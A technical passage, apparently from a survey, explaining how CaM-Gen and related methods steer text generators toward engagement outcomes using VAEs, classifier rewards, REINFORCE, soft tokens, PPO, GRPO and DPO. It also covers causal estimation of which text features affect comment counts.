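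A small leak of label information into z matters less for steering than for fairness, because steering only requires the label to be more informative to the decoder than what remains in z. A bigger problem is that outcome metrics can depend on the content itself. A review's sentiment can change while its subject stays the same, but an article's subject affects how many comments it gets, so an adversary that removed every clue to the comment count would also remove much of the content. CaM-Gen uses no adversary, so z can depend on the target.

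### Hu and colleagues' discriminator on the output

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, checked the generated sentence itself. Their model splits the hidden plan into an unstructured part, z, which holds whatever useful information the encoder learns to extract, and a structured code, c, which holds the attributes a user wants to set, such as sentiment and tense. The code c serves as the target y.

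The generator's loss has three parts:

L = L_VAE + 0.1 · L_y + 0.1 · L_z

L_VAE is the negative of the usual lower bound, with the code as an extra input to the decoder. Minimizing it trains the model to write plausible sentences.

L_y comes from a discriminator, an auxiliary classifier that predicts the attribute of a generated sentence. The generator produces a sentence from randomly drawn z and y, and its loss is −log q(y | sentence). If y is "positive" and the discriminator assigns "positive" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.2 it is 1.61. Hu and colleagues gave the discriminator the generator's word probabilities instead of the chosen words so that gradients could pass back to the generator.

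L_z is the independence constraint. The encoder is trained to recover, from the generated sentence, the z that produced it. If switching the code from negative to positive also changed the sentence's subject or tone, the encoder would recover a different z, and the loss would rise. In one pair generated with the constraint, the negative sentence was "the film is strictly routine!" and the positive one was "the film is full of imagination." In a pair generated without it, the first sentence was about the acting and the second was about how much fun the movie was. Hu and colleagues support the constraint only with such examples and do not measure its effect.

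They first trained the VAE on about 1.4 million movie-review sentences with random codes, so the code meant nothing at that stage. Then they alternated two kinds of update, adapting the older wake-sleep method. In the "wake" phase, the encoder supplies z for a real sentence, the discriminator supplies the code, and the generator learns to reconstruct the sentence from both. In the "sleep" phase, the generator writes sentences from random z and random codes. These sentences are used to train the generator through L_y and L_z, and also to train the discriminator, with the requested codes as labels.

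This arrangement needs few labels, and those for different attributes can come from separate collections. For tense, Hu and colleagues used only a list of 5,250 words and phrases. For sentiment, they tried three sources of labels and compared their model with a semi-supervised VAE, which has no discriminator and learns to reconstruct labeled examples from their labels. They generated 30,000 sentences with each model and used a separate sentiment classifier, 90% accurate on real test sentences, to check whether the sentences had the requested sentiment.

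| Source of sentiment labels | Semi-supervised VAE | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2,837 sentences | 0.822 | 0.851 |
| 250 sentences | 0.679 | 0.707 |
| 2,700 single words | 0.660 | 0.701 |

The full method added 2.8 to 4.1 points. The number of labeled sentences mattered more, since cutting it from 2,837 to 250 lowered the score by 14 points. This fits the method, because the generator can't learn distinctions that its discriminator gets wrong. An ordinary classifier trained on the word list correctly classified only 70.1% of real test sentences. Adding generated sentences to its training data raised that to 73.3%.

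All the sentences had at most 15 words. In a sentence that short, one or two words can determine the sentiment, and a classifier can find them easily. Even so, the model sometimes produced nonsense such as "he is a horrible actor 's most part". Extending the method to news articles and comment counts means working with much longer texts and a target that no particular words express.

### CaM-Gen's results

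Goyal and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' dialogue model as their baseline CVAE. "Metric-guided" is their own version, trained with the non-causal bound. The figures are control accuracies in percent.

| Outcome metric | Baseline CVAE | Metric-guided CVAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (Webhose) | 51.37 | 54.43 | 3.06 |
| Replies (Webhose) | 50.58 | 56.14 | 5.56 |
| Comments (New York Times) | 39.12 | 44.42 | 5.30 |
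| Upvotes (New York Times) | 37.06 | 43.21 | 6.15 |

The improvement is consistent but small. On participation, the better model is only about two points above the share of "low" articles in the data. On the four metrics, it is 2.8 to 5.5 points below the GPT-2 version with target insertions, which was trained on L_G alone.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the transformer's better language to pretraining. GPT-2 had already learned from a huge collection of web text, whereas the recurrent networks learned to write only from CaM-Gen's two article collections. They add that the CVAE's lower control scores may partly reflect its clumsy prose, because their classifiers were trained on fluent articles and may misjudge a broken sentence regardless of its other features.

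The task may also limit the CVAE's performance. The model learns to write one sentence at a time, but the engagement class applies to the whole article, and most sentences in a popular article probably contain little information about why it was popular.

With only a marker in front of the text, GPT-2 scored within about 2.5 points of the baseline CVAE on every metric, sometimes above and sometimes below, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the gap in control. GPT-2 outscored the CVAE once the target also entered its attention and normalization layers. The two generators differ in size, design and training data, and the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

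Results from Optimus suggest that the hidden vector itself isn't the handicap. The model uses BERT, a pretrained transformer, to read text and GPT-2 as the decoder. On the Penn Treebank, earlier VAEs with small recurrent networks had perplexities between 97 and 109, and an ordinary recurrent model had 100. Optimus reached 23.6, slightly better than the 24.2 of a fine-tuned GPT-2. With an additional network that turned the label into a suitable z, Optimus produced the requested sentiment in short Yelp reviews 99.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for Hu and colleagues' method.

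### VAEs and large language models

In the 2020 Optimus paper, Li and colleagues acknowledged that practitioners rarely used VAEs for language, and hoped a large pretrained one would revive interest. Some researchers continued this work. *LlaMaVAE* (2023) joined a sentence encoder to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, although its training sentences averaged only 8 to 12 words. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) keeps the original aim of a compact sentence space in which a person can adjust meaning by changing z.

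Most recent work uses the hidden vector for something other than a user's target. Fleuret trained transformers with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters as conditional VAEs, adding the random input halfway through the layers. After a trillion training tokens, the larger model scored 29.9% on a programming test and 62.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while an ordinary transformer scored 26.8% and 59.2%. On several other tests, it matched the ordinary transformer or did slightly worse. The extra parts increased computation by about 3%.

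The larger models also needed a limit on the information in z. They trained normally at up to two bits per token, but at four bits the encoder learned to pass the tokens straight through, and performance on the tests collapsed.

*Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses hidden vectors to guide a transformer decoder, and fits those vectors to each text with extra computation. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains a text VAE first and then a diffusion model, which turns noise into a finished z in many small steps. The VAE's decoder converts z into words, so the VAE translates between text and a space that suits the diffusion model.

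Separating attributes also has uses outside generation. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses discriminators to keep a document's style and content in separate hidden vectors, in order to identify the document's author.

For a named attribute such as sentiment, prompting a large model is now far simpler than training a CVAE. Fleuret's hidden variables don't replace the prompt, because the model learns them without labels and no setting is marked "positive" or "many comments".

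## Training a generator on a classifier's score

The metric loss in CaM-Gen's GPT-2 version penalizes the generator for writing articles that miss the target. In one training step, the generator receives a target such as "high", a topic and some keywords, and writes an article x̃. An auxiliary classifier then estimates the probability that x̃ belongs to the target class. Goyal and colleagues call this probability P_F(y | x̃) and define the loss as

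L_metric = E[ −log P_F(y | x̃) ]

where E is the average over targets and generated articles. Hu and colleagues derived the same kind of loss from their discriminator's score. The training program adds L_metric to L_G with equal weight, so the generator still has to imitate real articles while it learns to raise its score.

### fastText and past articles

The classifier is fastText, which researchers at Facebook released in 2016. It stores a vector for every word, averages the vectors of the words in a text, and multiplies the average by a matrix to get one number per class:

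P_F(y | x) = softmax( B · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N )

Here v₁ to v_N are the word vectors and B is the matrix. The softmax turns the results into probabilities that add to 1. Goyal and colleagues trained the classifier on past articles and the engagement class each had reached. Training adjusts the word vectors and B to make the correct class more probable. Both then stay fixed while the generator is trained.

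This design is very fast, but it loses information about word order and length. fastText can add vectors for short word sequences but otherwise ignores order, so a jumbled article can score about as well as a readable one with the same words. Because fastText averages its vectors, pasting an article twice into the same file would barely change its score. P_F therefore can't directly reward a shorter article, even if shorter articles draw more comments, which is one reason for CaM-Gen to have a separate loss for features such as word count. The fastText classifiers in the study also misclassify about one in five held-out articles, and a generator trained on their scores learns from those errors too.

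### Why a sampled word blocks the gradient

Training adjusts each parameter using the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. This is straightforward for L_G because a slight change in a parameter slightly changes the probability of each real token. But the tokens in a generated article are drawn at random from the model's probabilities, and a slight change in a parameter either leaves a drawn token the same or switches it to a different one.

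Suppose the next word is "dull" with probability 0.7 and "great" with probability 0.3. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "dull" if the number is below 0.7 and "great" otherwise. If training lowers that threshold to 0.699, the word and the classifier's score stay the same for 999 out of 1,000 random numbers, and for the remaining one the word changes and the score jumps. The derivative of the score with respect to the threshold is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so the training program can't use it to improve the generator.

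### REINFORCE

The score of one draw changes in jumps, but the average score over all possible draws changes smoothly. Write p(x) for the probability that the generator writes text x, and R(x) for the text's score, or reward. The average is

J = Σ p(x) · R(x)

and its gradient is

∇J = Σ R(x) · ∇p(x) = Σ p(x) · R(x) · ∇log p(x) = E[ R(x) · ∇log p(x) ]

The middle step works because the gradient of log p(x) is ∇p(x) divided by p(x). The final form is again an average over the generator's texts, so a program can estimate it by generating some texts, scoring them and averaging. This algorithm, called REINFORCE, needs the classifier's score but not the classifier's gradient, so the score could also come from a readability formula or readers' clicks.

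Take a generator that can write only two texts, the first with a probability of 0.7 and a score of 0.2, the second with a probability of 0.3 and a score of 0.9. The average score is 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.41. The generator computes its probabilities from raw numbers called logits. Raising the second text's logit slightly changes log p at a rate of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the second text and −0.3 for the first. The gradient for that logit is therefore

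0.7 · 0.2 · (−0.3) + 0.3 · 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.147

It is positive, so training should make the second text more probable. A step of size 1 along the gradient raises the second text's probability from 0.30 to 0.37 and the average score from 0.41 to 0.46.

A real program can't sum over all possible articles, so it estimates from a few samples. Drawing only the second text here gives an estimate of 0.63, more than four times too large, while drawing only the first gives −0.06, which has the wrong sign. REINFORCE makes any sampled text with a positive score more probable, even a poor one, and its estimate is correct only on average.

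The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average score, from every reward. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log p(x) is zero and subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged.

| Text drawn | Probability | Score | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.060 | 0.063 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.630 | 0.343 |
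| Average | | 0.41 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

With the baseline, both draws push in the right direction, and the variance of the estimate falls from 0.100 to 0.016.

Articles are much harder than this example. The log-probability of an article is the sum over its tokens, and REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same score. If one bad paragraph lowers the score of a 500-token article, the tokens in the good paragraphs get the same low score. The variance of the gradient estimate therefore grows with the length of the text. Goyal and colleagues mention no baseline and trained on two articles at a time, so their estimates were probably very noisy.

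### Soft tokens

The alternative is to change the text so that a gradient can pass through it. Hu and colleagues did this by giving their discriminator word probabilities instead of words. In the example above, the classifier would receive a blend of 70% of the vector for "dull" and 30% of the vector for "great". The generator also takes this blend as its input for the next step. A small change in a parameter changes the blend and the score slightly, so the generator can be trained by ordinary gradient descent.

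No real text contains such a blend. Hu and colleagues made the blends more like words by dividing the logits o by a temperature τ:

weight of token i = exp(oᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1, the weights are 0.70 and 0.30. At τ = 0.5, they are 0.84 and 0.16, and at τ = 0.1, "dull" has almost all the weight. Hu and colleagues lowered the temperature during training, so the blends came to resemble single words.

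Blending biases the gradient, because the score of an average text differs from the average score of real texts. Suppose the two texts in the REINFORCE example differ in one word, and a two-class version of fastText scores the blend at τ = 1. The blend scores 0.423, compared with an expected score of 0.41, and the gradient is 0.184 instead of 0.147. That gradient has no sampling noise, but it is 25% too large, and more samples would not correct it. At a low temperature, the blend turns into the most probable word, so the classifier only scores "dull", although the generator would write "great" three times out of ten.

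Gumbel-softmax restores the randomness. It draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each token, converts it into noise g = −log(−log u), and adds g to the token's logit before applying the temperature:

weight of token i = exp((oᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((oⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

With noise of exactly this shape, "great" has the largest total 30% of the time, as in ordinary sampling. If the noise is 0.2 for "dull" and 1.5 for "great", then "great" gets a weight of 0.61 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. Lower temperatures reduce the bias but make the gradient more erratic. In a variant called straight-through estimation, the classifier scores the winning word itself, but the gradient is still calculated from the blend.

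*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) compared these methods by training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to write positive continuations of movie reviews. A reward model trained on 5,000 other reviews supplied the score.

| Method | Average test reward | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax, plain | 0.590 | 68.44 |
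| PPO | 0.510 | not given |

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE. The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax clearly did best, but the plain version contradicts a proposition in Nel's paper. The proposition states that Gumbel-softmax gradients vary no more than REINFORCE gradients, and here they varied more than a thousand times as much. Low noise therefore depends on how a method handles soft tokens, not just on using them.

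Soft tokens can also disrupt the generator, which learned to read real words. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies Gumbel-softmax to reasoning models, and raising its temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 made training collapse. The paper attributes this to the blends moving outside the range of inputs the model had learned to process. Soft tokens worked better in *KEST* (Feng, Yi and colleagues, 2023), where a generator learned from its own earlier output rather than from a classifier's score. Replacing them with sampled tokens lowered the F1 score for topic control from 91.9 to 91.0 out of 100.

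The gradient also has to pass through the classifier, so the classifier must accept blends of the generator's tokens. Normally, fastText has its own vocabulary of whole words, while GPT-2 generates pieces of words, so Nel gave both models the same vocabulary.

### How CaM-Gen used the score

The CaM-Gen paper is unclear about which of these methods it used. According to the main text, sampling blocks the gradient, so the generator is trained with REINFORCE. According to the appendix, the output of the last transformer layer goes into the fastText model, which sounds like a soft-token method. The appendix may just be loosely describing generating text and then scoring it. If it is literal, the researchers must have converted GPT-2's output into something fastText could use, but the paper doesn't explain how. Anyone reproducing the system would need to know which method was used, because REINFORCE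 gives noisy gradients and soft tokens give biased ones.

The formula and the reward also differ, because L_metric contains log P_F while the REINFORCE step uses P_F itself as the reward. Both rise when the classifier becomes more confident in the target, but the logarithm gives more weight to gains at low scores. Raising an article's score from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the reward, but the first change adds 0.69 to the logarithm and the second adds only 0.02.

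The choice between training on P_F and on log P_F can change which generator counts as better. Suppose one generator always scores 0.5, while another scores 0.95 on 60% of its articles and 0.01 on the rest. The second has the higher average probability, 0.57 against 0.50, but the worse average logarithm, −1.87 against −0.69, because the logarithm heavily penalizes the 0.01 scores. Training on P_F suits a user who wants as many hits as possible, and training on log P_F suits one who wants to avoid bad misses. Control accuracy is based on the number of hits, so it is closer to P_F.

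Whichever version they ran, Goyal and colleagues reported higher control accuracy on all four outcome metrics when they added the metric loss (figures in percent):

| Outcome metric | L_G alone | L_G and metric loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (Webhose) | 59.94 | 62.78 | 2.84 |
| Replies (Webhose) | 59.87 | 60.17 | 0.30 |
| Comments (New York Times) | 49.85 | 53.82 | 3.97 |
| Upvotes (New York Times) | 46.02 | 53.66 | 7.64 |

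The gain on replies is negligible. The paper gives no error bars, but they can be estimated from its test sets, which hold a tenth of the articles. If one article was generated per test article, the standard error of each gain would be about 1.1 points on Webhose and 2.3 on the *Times* data. The gains on upvotes and participation would then be clear, but the gain on comments would be uncertain. On three of the four metrics, inserting the target into GPT-2's layers had added more than the metric loss did. A fastText classifier also judged the results, so part of the gain may come from writing that suits fastText rather than readers.

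### Classifier rewards in current training

Researchers now usually apply this idea to a language model that already follows instructions. The model writes texts, a classifier or another scoring model rates them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the higher-scoring texts more probable. Most systems also subtract a penalty from the score for moving far from the original model, which limits how much the generator can exploit the scorer's mistakes.

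PPO limits how much one batch of texts can change the model. It compares a token's probability under the new and old models, ρ = p_new/p_old, and multiplies the ratio by the advantage A, which is how much better the reward was than expected. The objective is

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further brings no more credit. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward.

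Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. As *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) sets it out, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Four texts with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The group average is a baseline of the kind used with REINFORCE. Because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 produce the same four advantages. If the scorer predicts comments unreliably, GRPO can give small, meaningless differences between texts as much weight as large ones.

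The form of the reward matters as well. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, trained a model to rewrite text at four reading levels or with one of five star ratings. They began by having GPT-4o-mini write examples and kept those that a classifier assigned to the requested level. After fine-tuning their smaller model on these, they applied PPO. For star ratings, the reward was a classifier's probability for the target, as in CaM-Gen. For reading level, it was a bell curve around the target score s:

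R = exp( −(measured score − s)² / 2σ² )

If σ is 10, a text that misses the target by 10 points gets a reward of 0.61, and one that misses by 20 gets 0.14, so the reward distinguishes a near miss from a bad one. A class probability doesn't do this directly. When the target in CaM-Gen is "low", a text with a 10% probability of "low" gets the same reward whether the other 90% goes to "medium" or "high".

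Gu and colleagues also used a reward for preserving the original meaning. PPO reduced the average miss on a 100-point readability scale from 8.81 to 6.39, or by 27%, but on star ratings only from 0.2234 to 0.2185 of a star, or by 2%. The graded reward may explain some of the difference. Fine-tuning had also left little to correct on star ratings, and reading ease comes from an exact formula, whereas a classifier has to estimate a review's rating. A reward for using words typical of the target level reduced the readability miss further, to 5.55, so rewarding word choice alone worked better there than rewarding the overall score.

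A single score seldom covers everything a user wants. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a weight of 0.6 to a trained model's rating of stylistic similarity, 0.3 to content and 0.1 to completeness. The weights determine how far a gain on one score can offset a loss on another. A story that gains 0.1 in style can lose almost 0.2 in content and still receive a higher reward.

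### Rewards for clicks

Advertising provides the closest modern counterpart to CaM-Gen, because the target is a measured outcome. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to rewrite advertisers' text. Their reward model learned from cases in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same image, title and target audience. From each case they made pairs, with the text that had the higher click rate as the winner. The reward model assigns every text a number r, and training fits

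probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A's number is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. Jiang and colleagues also tried a model that predicted the click rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. The reward has to rank similar texts well because the generator rewrites the same ad in different ways.

As in Upworthy's headline tests, little but the wording differs within a pair, whereas CaM-Gen's classifier learns from articles on different subjects and can reward a text for its topic. PPO then maximized

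reward − β · (distance from the original model) − α · (number of tokens)

The last term was necessary because the model tended to write ads that were too long. Advertisers ultimately want purchases, but Jiang and colleagues chose clicks because purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is a much noisier signal.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines success as the click rate of a generated ad minus that of a human-written ad for the same product. The human ad's click rate is a baseline that doesn't depend on the generator. Without it, an ad for a popular product would get a high reward even if the text was poor. *RELATE* (2026) combines purchases and other conversions with text quality and diversity in one reward. It also assigns credit within an ad to deal with rare and delayed rewards.

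Preference training can skip the reward model altogether. In its best-known form, direct preference optimization, the program takes a preferred text w and a rejected text l and minimizes

−log sigmoid( β · [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

where p₀ is the original model and the sigmoid converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the preferred text's probability and halves the other's, the loss falls to 0.63 at β = 0.1. No gradient has to pass through a sampled word, because both texts already exist. A classifier can still take part by choosing the winner of each pair. The method then uses only the order of the two scores, so winning by 0.51 to 0.50 counts as much as winning by 0.9 to 0.1.

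### Using the classifier while writing

All these methods change the generator's parameters. A classifier can instead steer an unchanged model during generation, using the rule p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x). Raising the classifier's factor p(y | x) to a power above 1 strengthens the steering.

The classifier and a model of plausible text are both necessary. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) tested "bare classifier inversion", which generates text from the desired classifier output without a model of plausible text. The target was a restaurant review with a given sentiment, cuisine and tense. The results averaged 0.80 of the three attributes, as scored by another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. None of the 20 texts was a fluent review, since nine were repetitive or scrambled and the other eleven had drifted to subjects such as city news. A version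 that added a learned prior, which models plausible text, averaged 2.45 attributes.

PPLM, from 2019, applies the rule with gradients. Before choosing each token, it calculates which change to the language model's internal vectors would raise the classifier's score for the target, shifts them in that direction and predicts the token again. GeDi, published in 2021, avoids those gradients by using a small language model trained to write text for each label. If this model gives "great" a probability of 0.09 under the label "positive" and 0.03 under "negative", and the labels were equally likely beforehand, then the probability of "positive" given "great" is 0.75. Running the model once per label gives this probability for every possible next token.

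All such methods have to judge text before it is finished. This is harder for an outcome such as the number of comments than for sentiment, because the opening of a news article gives little indication of how many people will reply. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of word sequences, to calculate the average classifier score over possible continuations. The calculation requires a simplified classifier in which each token contributes separately to the score.

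Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, judge finished drafts instead. They first fine-tune a separate Llama 2 model for each attribute and combine the models' token probabilities with a weighted geometric mean. If a model for joy gives a word a probability of 0.4 and a model for formality gives it 0.1, equal weights produce 0.2 before rescaling. Classifiers then score the draft, and the system calculates

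E = Σ αᵢ · |scoreᵢ − targetᵢ| + Σ βⱼ · |scoreⱼ − previous scoreⱼ|

The first sum measures how far the text is from its targets. The second penalizes changes in attributes that the rewrite should preserve. If joy scores 0.6 against a target of 0.9, and formality falls from 0.5 to 0.4, E is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 with all weights set to 1. Another Llama 2 model turns the scores into an instruction, such as to increase joy and keep the theme of courage, and the generator rewrites the text. The generator therefore receives the classifiers' scores as words, and no gradient is needed.

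On short everyday stories, C3TG reached 90.4% attribute accuracy. Its drafts reached 65.2%, so rewriting them added about 25 points. However, prompting a language model alone reached 89.5%. The gap was larger on more open-ended stories, where C3TG reached 85.6% and prompting reached 80.0%. C3TG took 1.6 times as long as the fastest method in the comparison.

Older methods can use far more computing resources than that. Lorandi and Belz measured how long each system took to write one text with a requested sentiment, and how much memory it used. BOLT, in the table below, adds adjustable biases to the token scores and tunes them with gradients. Prior CTG is a fine-tuned GPT-2 system.

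| System | Language model | Seconds per text | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | GPT-2 medium | 37.42 | 1.5 |
| BOLT | GPT-2 large | 22.80 | 3.7 |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | 2.84 | 9.4 |
| LLaMa2 with a plain prompt | LLaMa2 70B | 1.91 | 137.9 |
| Prior CTG | GPT-2 medium | 0.35 | 6.6 |

The language models differ in size, so the times don't isolate how much time steering adds. If anything, the comparison understates how slow PPLM's steering is, because PPLM was 13 times slower than GeDi with a much smaller model. It also took over 100 times as long as Prior CTG, which uses the same GPT-2. Despite the extra time, PPLM produced the requested sentiment less often than Prior CTG on one shared set of prompts (82.2% of the time, compared with 91.6%). BOLT was slower still when it had to include required keywords, taking 289 seconds per text.

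Training a generator takes more computing time at the start than steering during writing, but each text then takes little. Goyal and colleagues needed about 14 hours on four GPUs to train CaM-Gen on the Webhose articles. At the speed Lorandi and Belz measured, PPLM would write only about 1,350 texts in that time. Steering during writing therefore suits a few texts or a target that changes often, while a publisher with a fixed target and thousands of articles would do better to train the generator.

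## Estimating which text features change the outcome

Suppose the short articles on a news site get more comments than the long ones. Shortening a long article still might not bring it more comments. The short ones may be mostly about politics, which attracts comments whatever the article's length, and the long ones mostly about local planning decisions. Topic is then a confounder, because it influences both length and the number of comments. A generator that learned to write short articles from this pattern would be copying a feature of political articles that may not itself attract comments.

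CaM-Gen tries to avoid this mistake by estimating what would happen if one feature changed and the rest of the article stayed the same.

### Treatments and potential outcomes

Statisticians call the feature in question the treatment, as in a medical trial. In the simplest case it has two values, such as t = 1 for an article with short sentences and t = 0 for one without. Each article then has two potential outcomes, y₁ if it ran with short sentences and y₀ if it ran without them. The average treatment effect is the average difference over all articles:

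ATE = E[ y₁ − y₀ ]

Each article ran in only one form, so we can observe only one of its two outcomes. Comparing the articles that had short sentences with those that did not gives the ATE only if the two groups would have done equally well with the same kind of sentences. Randomly assigning sentence length would make the groups comparable on average, but in an archive the writers and editors chose the sentences.

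The propensity score measures how uneven those choices were. It is the probability that an article with known characteristics x, such as its topic, has the treatment:

π(x) = P(t = 1 | x)

### Weighting by the propensity score

In this invented archive of 200 articles, political reporters favor short sentences and local reporters do not.

| Topic | Sentences | Articles | Share with many comments |
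|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Short | 80 | 0.7 |
| Politics | Long | 20 | 0.6 |
| Local | Short | 20 | 0.3 |
| Local | Long | 80 | 0.2 |

Of the 100 articles with short sentences, 62 drew many comments, compared with 28 of the 100 with long ones, so the naive gap is 0.34. But within each topic the gap is only 0.10. The rest arises because political articles draw more comments and more often have short sentences.

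Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to articles whose treatment was unusual for their topic:

ATE = (1/n) Σ [ tᵢyᵢ / π(xᵢ) − (1 − tᵢ)yᵢ / (1 − π(xᵢ)) ]

Here n is the number of articles, and yᵢ is 1 if article i drew many comments and 0 otherwise. The propensity score is 0.8 for politics and 0.2 for local news. Each political article with short sentences gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the 80 of them count as 100. Each local article with short sentences gets a weight of 5, so those 20 also count as 100. The weighted group now has the same mix of topics as the whole archive, and its share of popular articles is

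(56/0.8 + 6/0.2) / 200 = 0.50

For long sentences, the same calculation gives (12/0.2 + 16/0.8) / 200 = 0.40. The weighted estimate of the effect is 0.10.

### Why one correct model is enough

In a real archive, x has many parts and a model has to estimate the propensity scores, so they can be wrong. Another approach is to train an outcome model, which predicts an article's result with the treatment, ŷ₁(x), and without it, ŷ₀(x). That model can be wrong too. Goyal and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator, which combines the two. Rearranged slightly, their formulas are

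estimate of y₁ = ŷ₁(x) + t · (y − ŷ₁(x)) / π(x)

estimate of y₀ = ŷ₀(x) + (1 − t) · (y − ŷ₀(x)) / (1 − π(x))

Each line starts with the prediction and, if the article really had that treatment, adds the prediction error, weighted as before. The ATE is the average difference between the two lines.

If the outcome model is correct, its errors average zero for every kind of article, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If the propensity scores are correct, the weighted errors average to the outcome model's mean error over the whole archive, so adding that average to the model's estimate removes the error.

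For example, an outcome model that ignores topic might predict 0.62 for every article with short sentences, which is 0.12 above the true average of 0.50. With correct propensity scores, the weighted errors are 80 · 0.08/0.8 = 8 for politics and 20 · (−0.32)/0.2 = −32 for local news. Their sum is −24, and dividing it by all 200 articles gives the correction needed, −0.12.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Estimated effect |
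|---|---|---|
| Ignores topic | Correct | 0.10 |
| Correct | 0.5 for every article | 0.10 |
| Ignores topic | 0.5 for every article | 0.34 |

If the topics had not been recorded, neither model could include them, and the estimator would return the naive gap of 0.34. Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model but does not correct for a confounder missing from the data.

### CaM-Gen's estimates

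For the Webhose articles, Goyal and colleagues tried eight features: the number of words, sentences, paragraphs, nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns. For the *New York Times*, they added images, links and slideshows. They used feed-forward neural networks with five layers of 128 units for the propensity and outcome models, and trained them for ten epochs on 90% of the articles.

The formulas above need a treatment with two values, whereas a word count can be any whole number. Goyal and colleagues mention a version for continuous treatments. They also report how often the propensity model classified articles correctly, which suggests that they split each count into "few" and "many", but they do not say where. Their main estimates are these:

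| Feature | Participation (Webhose) | Replies (Webhose) | Comments (NYT) | Upvotes (NYT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | −0.382 | −0.103 | −0.103 | −0.017 |
| Sentence count | 1.231 | 1.445 | 0.020 | −0.050 |
| Noun count | −1.476 | −0.159 | −0.006 | −0.024 |
| Verb count | 0.159 | −0.818 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Adjective count | −0.236 | 0.953 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

A feature counted as causal on Webhose if its estimated effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction. All five features in the table passed on both Webhose metrics, and the other three failed. The paper's appendix sets a cut-off of 0.01 for the *New York Times*, and seven of the eleven features passed it on each metric. At 0.1, only word count would have passed for comments and nothing would have passed for upvotes.

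These cut-offs are thresholds for the size of an effect, although Goyal and colleagues call them significance levels. Statistical significance depends on how easily chance could have produced the estimate, which can't be judged without a standard error, and the paper doesn't give any.

It also leaves the unit of the effects unclear. If the researchers coded the classes as 0, 1 and 2, a noun effect of −1.48 would move the average article down by one and a half classes, which is hard to believe. If they used raw counts, an effect of 1.45 replies would be tiny next to the mean of about 130. It would also be well within the noise, because with a standard deviation of 447 replies, even a simple comparison of two equal halves of the archive would have a standard error of about 4.5 replies.

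Some of the estimated effects also have suspicious signs. More verbs supposedly raise participation but lower replies, and adjectives do the reverse. Both metrics describe the same discussions of the same articles, so a real effect would be unlikely to reverse between them. The word-count effect is −0.1034 for both Webhose replies and *Times* comments. These collections are unrelated, so the match to four decimal places may be a copying error.

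### Confounders missing from the archive

The estimates are valid only if x contains every factor that influences both the feature and the outcome. Goyal and colleagues define x as the article's other text features. They write that their analysis accounts for differences in topic but list no topic variable among the covariates.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) explains why archives are so unreliable here. The time of publication, author, topic and accompanying picture all affect how a text does, and all can correlate with writing style. Famous authors can have audiences many times larger than others, whatever they write. For comments, news value and placement also matter, and the number of verbs captures very little of either. A brief report that schools will close tomorrow gets more replies than a long feature about baking at home,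 and editors will also put it at the top of the page.

Sometimes a stand-in for the missing factor exists. *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) considers doctors choosing between two drugs for stroke patients. An irregular heartbeat affects both the choice and the recovery but is missing from the database. A language model could guess whether a patient had the condition from their notes, but some guesses would be wrong, so treating them as facts would leave some bias.

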